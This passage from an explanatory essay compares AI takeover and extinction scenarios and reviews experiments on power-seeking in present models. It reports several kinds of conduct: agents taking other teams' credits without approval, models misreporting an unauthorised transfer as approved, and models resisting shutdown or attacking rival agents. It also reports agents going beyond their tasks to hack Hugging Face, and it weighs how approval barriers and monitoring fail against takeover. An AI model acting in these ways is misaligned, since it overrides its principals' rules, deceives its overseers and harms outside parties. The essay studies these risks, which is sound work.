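| Scenario | How people lose control | How people die | Who plans it | AI systems | Intent to kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Quickly in Bostrom's version, slowly if the AI waits | Over years or decades if it uses up what they need | The AI | One | Not necessary |
| Race ending of *AI 2027* | Over months, as the AI gains influence and permissions | Most within hours, about two and a half years later | The AI | One in the lead, with Chinese rivals | Yes |
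| Production web | Over years, through competition | Gradually, as food, water and oxygen run out | Nobody | Many | No |
| Perfect storm | Over years, then suddenly after a cyberattack | In the collapse and the wars that follow | Nobody plans the collapse | Many | No |

The extinction at the end of *AI 2027* takes a few hours, but calling it sudden leaves out the earlier period when people could have prevented it.

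### Whether a catastrophe is a single event

Kasirzadeh quotes Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and says it must be the point where humanity failed. She takes this as support for the conventional picture of AI risk, in which disaster is sudden.

Ord can also be read as saying that a process may take decades and still pass a point after which people can't recover. For a paperclip maximiser, this would be the moment when nobody could stop it any more, perhaps years before the first death. On this reading, a decisive moment is compatible with a slow extinction. Ord does accept that some dangers build up slowly, since he has compared nuclear weapons, which could cause a sudden catastrophe, with climate change, which he calls a gradual, continuous process.

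Some gradual losses of control may have no decisive moment. Suppose people's chance of ever regaining control starts at 100 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current value every year. It is about 35 per cent after ten years, 12 per cent after 20 and half a per cent after 50. The largest fall in any one year is ten percentage points, and it comes in the first year, when hardly anyone would be worried. Nothing special would happen on the day the chance fell below 1 per cent, so calling that day the decisive event would be arbitrary.

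Ord's description therefore fits *AI 2027* well, because the scenario puts people's probable last chance to keep control in a particular month, December 2027. It also fits the perfect storm if the cyberattack makes recovery impossible. It is much less informative about the production web, in which people lose influence through thousands of ordinary business decisions. His definition usefully directs attention to the loss of control instead of the deaths, but people could still lose control without noticing when it happened.

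### What surveys of researchers found

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2021) asked researchers in AI safety and governance which kinds of catastrophe they found most likely. Earlier surveys had mostly asked how likely any catastrophe was. In one, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, technical AI researchers put the chance at around 7 per cent, while people in more speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put it at around 20 per cent.

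Respondents to the 2021 survey had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among several scenarios. On average, they gave 16 per cent to a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, 18 per cent to the quiet ending of *What failure looks like* and 16 per cent to its violent ending. War and misuse together got 26 per cent, and other scenarios got 25 per cent.

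Respondents gave the two slow takeover stories together about twice as much probability as the sudden one. But they disagreed considerably, and the categories overlapped. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett advised readers to treat the results cautiously and only as a rough guide. The survey also predates the systems that now make these questions urgent, so it is better evidence of what specialists thought in 2021 than of what they think now.

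Newer surveys are larger but don't distinguish between routes to catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a result from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The 1,321 who answered one question gave a median probability of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Because the question combines the two outcomes, someone who expected a robot war and someone who expected a slow loss of influence could have given the same answer.

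For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1 per cent. Slightly fewer chose the loss of a shared sense of reality. These risks resemble those that combine in the perfect storm, but the experts were choosing sources of harm over five years and may not have expected them to combine into anything worse.

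*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. People could support that policy because they feared either a sudden takeover or a gradual one.

### Warning signs and the last chance to act

If an AI could take control in days, people would have to act before anyone switched it on. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls for decisive risks, similar to those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI and plans for emergencies. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do to detect threats to the whole banking system. She doesn't say what levels of unemployment, distrust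 or surveillance would be dangerous. Without some idea of these levels, regulators could measure a decline accurately and still not know when to intervene.

In the perfect storm scenario, people could also make society better able to survive a shock. Spare electrical transformers and hospitals that work without a network connection would reduce the damage from a blackout, whoever caused it. These measures would do very little against a system like Agent-5, which gains power by giving officials what they want.

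Luuk's chain suggests that even if people can't limit what a system knows, they can still make it hard for the system to turn that knowledge into control. For example, a dangerous action could require approval from several people, or a physical key. In his simulation, adding such barriers in a digital setting reduced a superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The advantage shrinks because both agents have to wait. If one agent needs 10 days to find a way forward and another needs 90, the first is nine times as fast. If both must then wait 30 days for approval, they take 40 and 120 days, and the first is only three times as fast.

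*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that human approval may give little protection if the reviewers lack information, time, competence or authority. In *AI 2027*, the committee that oversees Agent-5 lacks reliable information, so the AI would still end up in control even if every approval followed the rules.

The last chance to stop the production web comes before its factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Useful early signs might be automated firms trading mostly with each other, or buying farmland faster than farmers do. Once a paperclip maximiser has taken control, even obvious signs such as a warming planet would come too late.

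Small accidents might provide a warning in a slow takeover. They are more likely when AI systems pursue crude goals and make no effort to hide the results, as in the production web. A system planning a treacherous turn would avoid causing them. Even with these warnings, engineers might fix each visible problem without correcting the goal behind it, which would delay the trouble until the systems were more powerful.

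Accidents can also do lasting damage. If AI advisers misled politicians or an automated system cut off a city's electricity, the public might demand better safeguards, but it might also lose trust in the institutions that would have to provide them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that catastrophe and gradual loss of influence can reinforce each other in this way. A government that has just lost its power grid to a cyberattack might decide that only an AI can react quickly enough to defend the grid, and permanently put an AI in control of it.

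## What tests and incidents with present AI systems show

Researchers can test smaller parts of the argument, though nobody can safely test whether an AI would turn the Earth into paperclips. They can check whether rewarding a model makes it more likely to seek power as a means to another goal. They can also check whether a model breaks rules that get in the way of a task, increases one quantity without limit, or takes what others need when supplies run short.

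### Whether rewards make a model seek power

A language model first learns to predict text, which isn't much like maximising paperclips. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning seems the stage of training most likely to turn a language model into something like a maximiser, if any stage does.

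In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios about avoiding shutdown, hacking computers, running extra copies, hiding unwanted behaviour, deceiving people and pretending to be aligned. The model being tested describes what it would do, and another language model judges whether the answer contains reasoning towards an instrumental goal.

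*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these scenarios to follow OLMo-3-7B-Think through its training. The model's developers have published versions from many stages. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding.

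After the first stage, the model gave instrumental answers in 19 of the 76 scenarios (25 per cent). This rose to 29 after the comparisons and peaked at 35 (46 per cent) early in reinforcement learning, before falling to 9 (12 per cent) in the finished model. Compared with the first stage, the finished model had stopped giving instrumental answers in 13 scenarios and started in 3. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. In a larger model from the same family, the number fell from 27 to 17.

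These results count against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always means more power-seeking. But the training rewarded correct answers to maths and coding problems, which a model can solve without money or extra copies of itself. A model rewarded for increasing a company's profits over several years might learn something very different. The trained model may also have kept the same tendencies and become less likely to write about them.

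In some of the scenarios, the prompt comes close to requesting the behaviour being tested. In one, an AI is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. It is told to include steps that people might not immediately notice and asked whether it would consider subtle approaches, so a model that suggests them is partly just answering the question.

Every version of OLMo-3 answered the same prompts, so wording alone can't explain the rise and fall. But later versions may have learned to react differently to suspicious wording. Alparslan and colleagues found that the prompts' framing of the situation explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. When they tried to remove the effect of harmful-sounding prompts statistically, the average score at each of the 16 stages stayed the same to three decimal places. This exact match suggests that their method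 leaves averages unchanged whatever the data, in which case it can't rule out an effect of wording.

The peak is also less certain than the final fall. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers then used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a second judge. The two agreed on 88 per cent of the finished model's answers but only 55 per cent of those at the peak. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words. Models often write longer reasoning as this kind of training continues, so some later responses may have ended before the model reached a plan.

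### Breaking rules to finish a task

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten models act, rather than what plans they describe, in seven simulated office tasks. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

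The prompt doesn't mention the shortcut, which the agent has to find among the files and tools. A program checks what the agent did, so the main results don't depend on a language model's judgement.

The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The researchers ran every task under eight conditions, with 210 runs in each. The counts below are calculated from the total and the differences the researchers report.

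| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical and "existential" stakes | 3 |
| Rule on the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The best evidence for instrumental behaviour is that the models rarely used the shortcut unless it helped with the task (17 versus 1), even though they had permission in both conditions. Blocking the official route had a large effect, while raising the stakes in the prompt had almost none.

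In 18 of the 86 cases, the policy allowed the shortcut. When the rule was clear and the official route was open, models took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or about 2 per cent.

The models behaved differently when they couldn't finish the budget task properly. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and said finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some models also misreported what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't think such statements prove deliberate deception, and they found no sign of coherent planning against users.

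Role-play is a less likely explanation here than in InstrumentalEval, because the agents did ordinary work with real files and tools. The researchers found clear signs in only 11 runs that a model suspected it was being tested, and the model took the shortcut in one of those. They can't rule out suspicions that the models didn't write down.

In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, but in only 4 of 18 after a reminder of the policy. A reminder of the rules wouldn't stop a paperclip maximiser that saw a safe way to get more paperclips. The Gemini models' tendency to put the task before the rules seems to have been much weaker.

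Other tests have looked at self-preservation. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) cites experiments by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which agents resisted deactivation or misrepresented what they were doing. Chin attributes this to pursuing a goal with tools and an awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct. The office tests fit his explanation, since usefulness made such a difference. But Wiedermann-Möller and his co-authors point out that a later analysis of one shutdown test found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of the resistance. An agent told to finish some maths problems may not know whether an announced shutdown takes priority.

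*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid such problems by looking for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, a model would be inconsistent if it favoured replacing an outdated system but opposed the same replacement when it was the system to be replaced. Bad wording would probably affect both answers, so a difference between them would be better evidence of bias than either answer alone.

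### Pushing one quantity up without limit

The paperclip maximiser never has enough paperclips, and *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models stop once they have enough. It gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, simple tasks based on biology and economics. Each model did each task ten times, with 100 steps per run, and received a score after every step.

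Both models could usually keep one randomly drifting quantity near a target. With two quantities, they often did well at first and then kept raising one of them far above its target. In one run, where the random changes were never more than about 7 units, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to a quantity that was already about 300 too high, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target.

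In another task, the models could harvest up to ten units a step, divided between two goods, and each extra unit of a good was worth less than the one before. The best strategy was therefore to keep the two in balance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it harvested only the first good. It finished with 1,076 units of that good and 154 of the other. An explicit hint about balance improved the results considerably but didn't prevent every failure.

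Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this to a runaway optimiser, but the resemblance is limited. A paperclip maximiser takes extreme actions because they raise its score, whereas GPT-4o mini's score got worse as it moved further from the target, so it wasn't maximising the score. It may have been copying its own recent actions, which the researchers call self-imitation. They also suggest that training may simply add up the scores for different goals, which doesn't reward a model for balancing them.

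*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, leaves open whether the failures come from limited ability, biased training or a deeper tendency. Role-play seems an unlikely cause, because the models saw little except numbers and scores. The prompt clearly mattered, since the hint helped. Even if the cause is just a bad habit, the failures could do harm in a system that controlled a fishery or a water supply. But a model that fails in this way is unlikely to carry out a thirty-year plan.

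### Competing for scarce energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents in a simulated world based on Sugarscape, a computer model of agents that gather food. The agents used energy to move or stay still, and they died when it ran out. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

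In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source of energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in half of theirs. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each model was tested only six times with each prompt. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and a difference at least that large would occur about 8 per cent of the time even if the prompt made no difference.

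The effect of the word "game" suggests that the agents' behaviour depended heavily on how they interpreted the situation. Even without that word, a prompt about two starving agents, one of which can kill the other, resembles many stories in a model's training data. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that training on huge amounts of text gives models habits related to survival. If so, the agents might fight because people in similar stories fight, rather than because they have worked out that energy would help with some further goal.

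The researchers also told agents to fetch treasure, sometimes by a route through lethal poison. GPT-4o always obeyed when the route was safe but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed, but they got only about half as far on the poisoned route as on the safe one. An agent that turned back didn't necessarily value its life above the task, because dying would also have stopped it from delivering the treasure.

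In a less harsh version of the simulation, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. This result bears more directly on unlimited acquisition, since some models stopped seeking more once they had enough, even in a simulation about survival.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 agents took part. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks but joined in anyway.

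The incident is better evidence than any of the simulations that a narrow goal can have wide side effects. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they harmed a real company that had nothing to do with their tasks, which can't be explained away as role-play. The incident also fits the office experiments, because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that many of the agents involved had been given impossible tasks. But the test asked the agents to exploit weaknesses in software, so hacking was already part of their assignment, and agents doing ordinary office work might not have tried it.

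The attack lasted days and served the tasks the agents already had, so the incident doesn't show that AI agents would gather resources for a long-term goal.

### What simple models leave out

None of these tests comes close to human extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) argue that it may be impossible to study extinction properly with current methods. They consider an extreme version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the extreme version, virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. They examine what a model would have to include to test the usual argument for this claim, without taking a position on whether the claim is true.

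They explain their approach with the example of a rocket pointed at the Moon. A critic says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stays still can't settle this dispute, however carefully someone solves the equations. The model has to include whatever the argument depends on, but it doesn't have to be accurate in every detail.

The argument for extinction says that people will specify their values imperfectly, that an AI will disrupt the world to gain resources, that extreme disruption would kill us, and that restrictions won't hold a sufficiently powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a useful model must be a serious attempt to represent the world and must also meet these conditions:

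- Whatever stands for people and their wellbeing has to be made of smaller parts, so that a goal can describe it wrongly. An agent that simply chooses between "help" and "harm" doesn't qualify.
- The agent can change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The agent has at least one way around restrictions, such as using other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or doing something its designers didn't know was possible.

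To prove anything about such a model, experts would also have to find a strategy and show that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for some kinds of poker, but each of the other conditions makes it harder. Nobody can do it for the real world, which meets all of those conditions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy world, built out of bits, illustrates the trade-off. They could prove what an optimal agent would do there, but the people in it are only a label on a region, and the agent has no restrictions to get around. Their theorem supports the claim that an indifferent agent would take resources, but it doesn't show whether real people could stop it.

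An experiment that directly tested whether AI would cause extinction would be unacceptable unless we already knew it was safe. Indirect tests may require ever more powerful AI, which would increase the danger if there is one. Kovarik and his co-authors therefore think that AI could pose a risk of extinction that present science can't detect. Their hypothesis is about unlimited optimisation, which they say may never be possible in practice. They think researchers might still learn something by studying parts of the problem separately.

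*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* includes a short result about one such part, the gap between a goal and what people want. Suppose the AI chooses the plan it scores highest, and its score for a plan never differs by more than ε from the plan's true value to people. The chosen plan is then at most 2ε worse than the best plan. This is because the best plan's score is at most ε below its true value, the chosen plan scores at least as high, and the chosen plan's true value is at most ε below its own score. For example, if the error is never more than 1 point out of 100, the chosen plan is at most 2 points worse than the best one.

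A small error in how an AI scores plans is harmless if it is small for every plan the AI could choose. Turning the Earth into paperclips would get a very high score and be worth nothing to people, so the error for that plan is enormous. Tests of ordinary plans wouldn't reveal it, so an AI can look almost perfectly aligned in a thousand factories and still have a goal that would be disastrous if it could take over the planet.

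### Whether to believe what nobody can test

A sceptic could draw the opposite conclusion from Kovarik's argument. If no test could count against a claim, no test can support it either, so we have little reason to be confident in it. People have made many frightening predictions that nobody could check at the time, and they can't all deserve the same alarm.

This objection is strongest against people who count every result as support. They may treat an AI that breaks rules in a test as a warning, and one that behaves well as hiding its aims. Suppose we give a system a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and think that a dangerous system would break the rules in a certain test 30 per cent of the time and a safe one 5 per cent. Our estimate should rise to 60 per cent if the system breaks the rules, and fall to about 16 per cent if it doesn't. The fall is small, as in the earlier example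 of the treacherous turn, but it can't be zero if breaking the rules would have raised our estimate.

The lack of a decisive test doesn't show that powerful AI would be safe, either. Anyone confident that it would be safe also has to rely on arguments and partial evidence. Several steps in the argument for extinction can be tested. The OLMo-3 results went against one prediction, and the office experiments supported another, that agents are more likely to take a shortcut when it is useful.

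A test of long-term resource gathering would give agents a task lasting weeks or months, and chances to acquire far more money or computing power than the task required. Some agents would have a fixed target, and others would be told to produce as much as possible. If the second group kept acquiring resources long before they had any use for them, under many different wordings of the instruction, that would be much better evidence for the paperclip argument than two simulated agents fighting over their last 20 units of energy.
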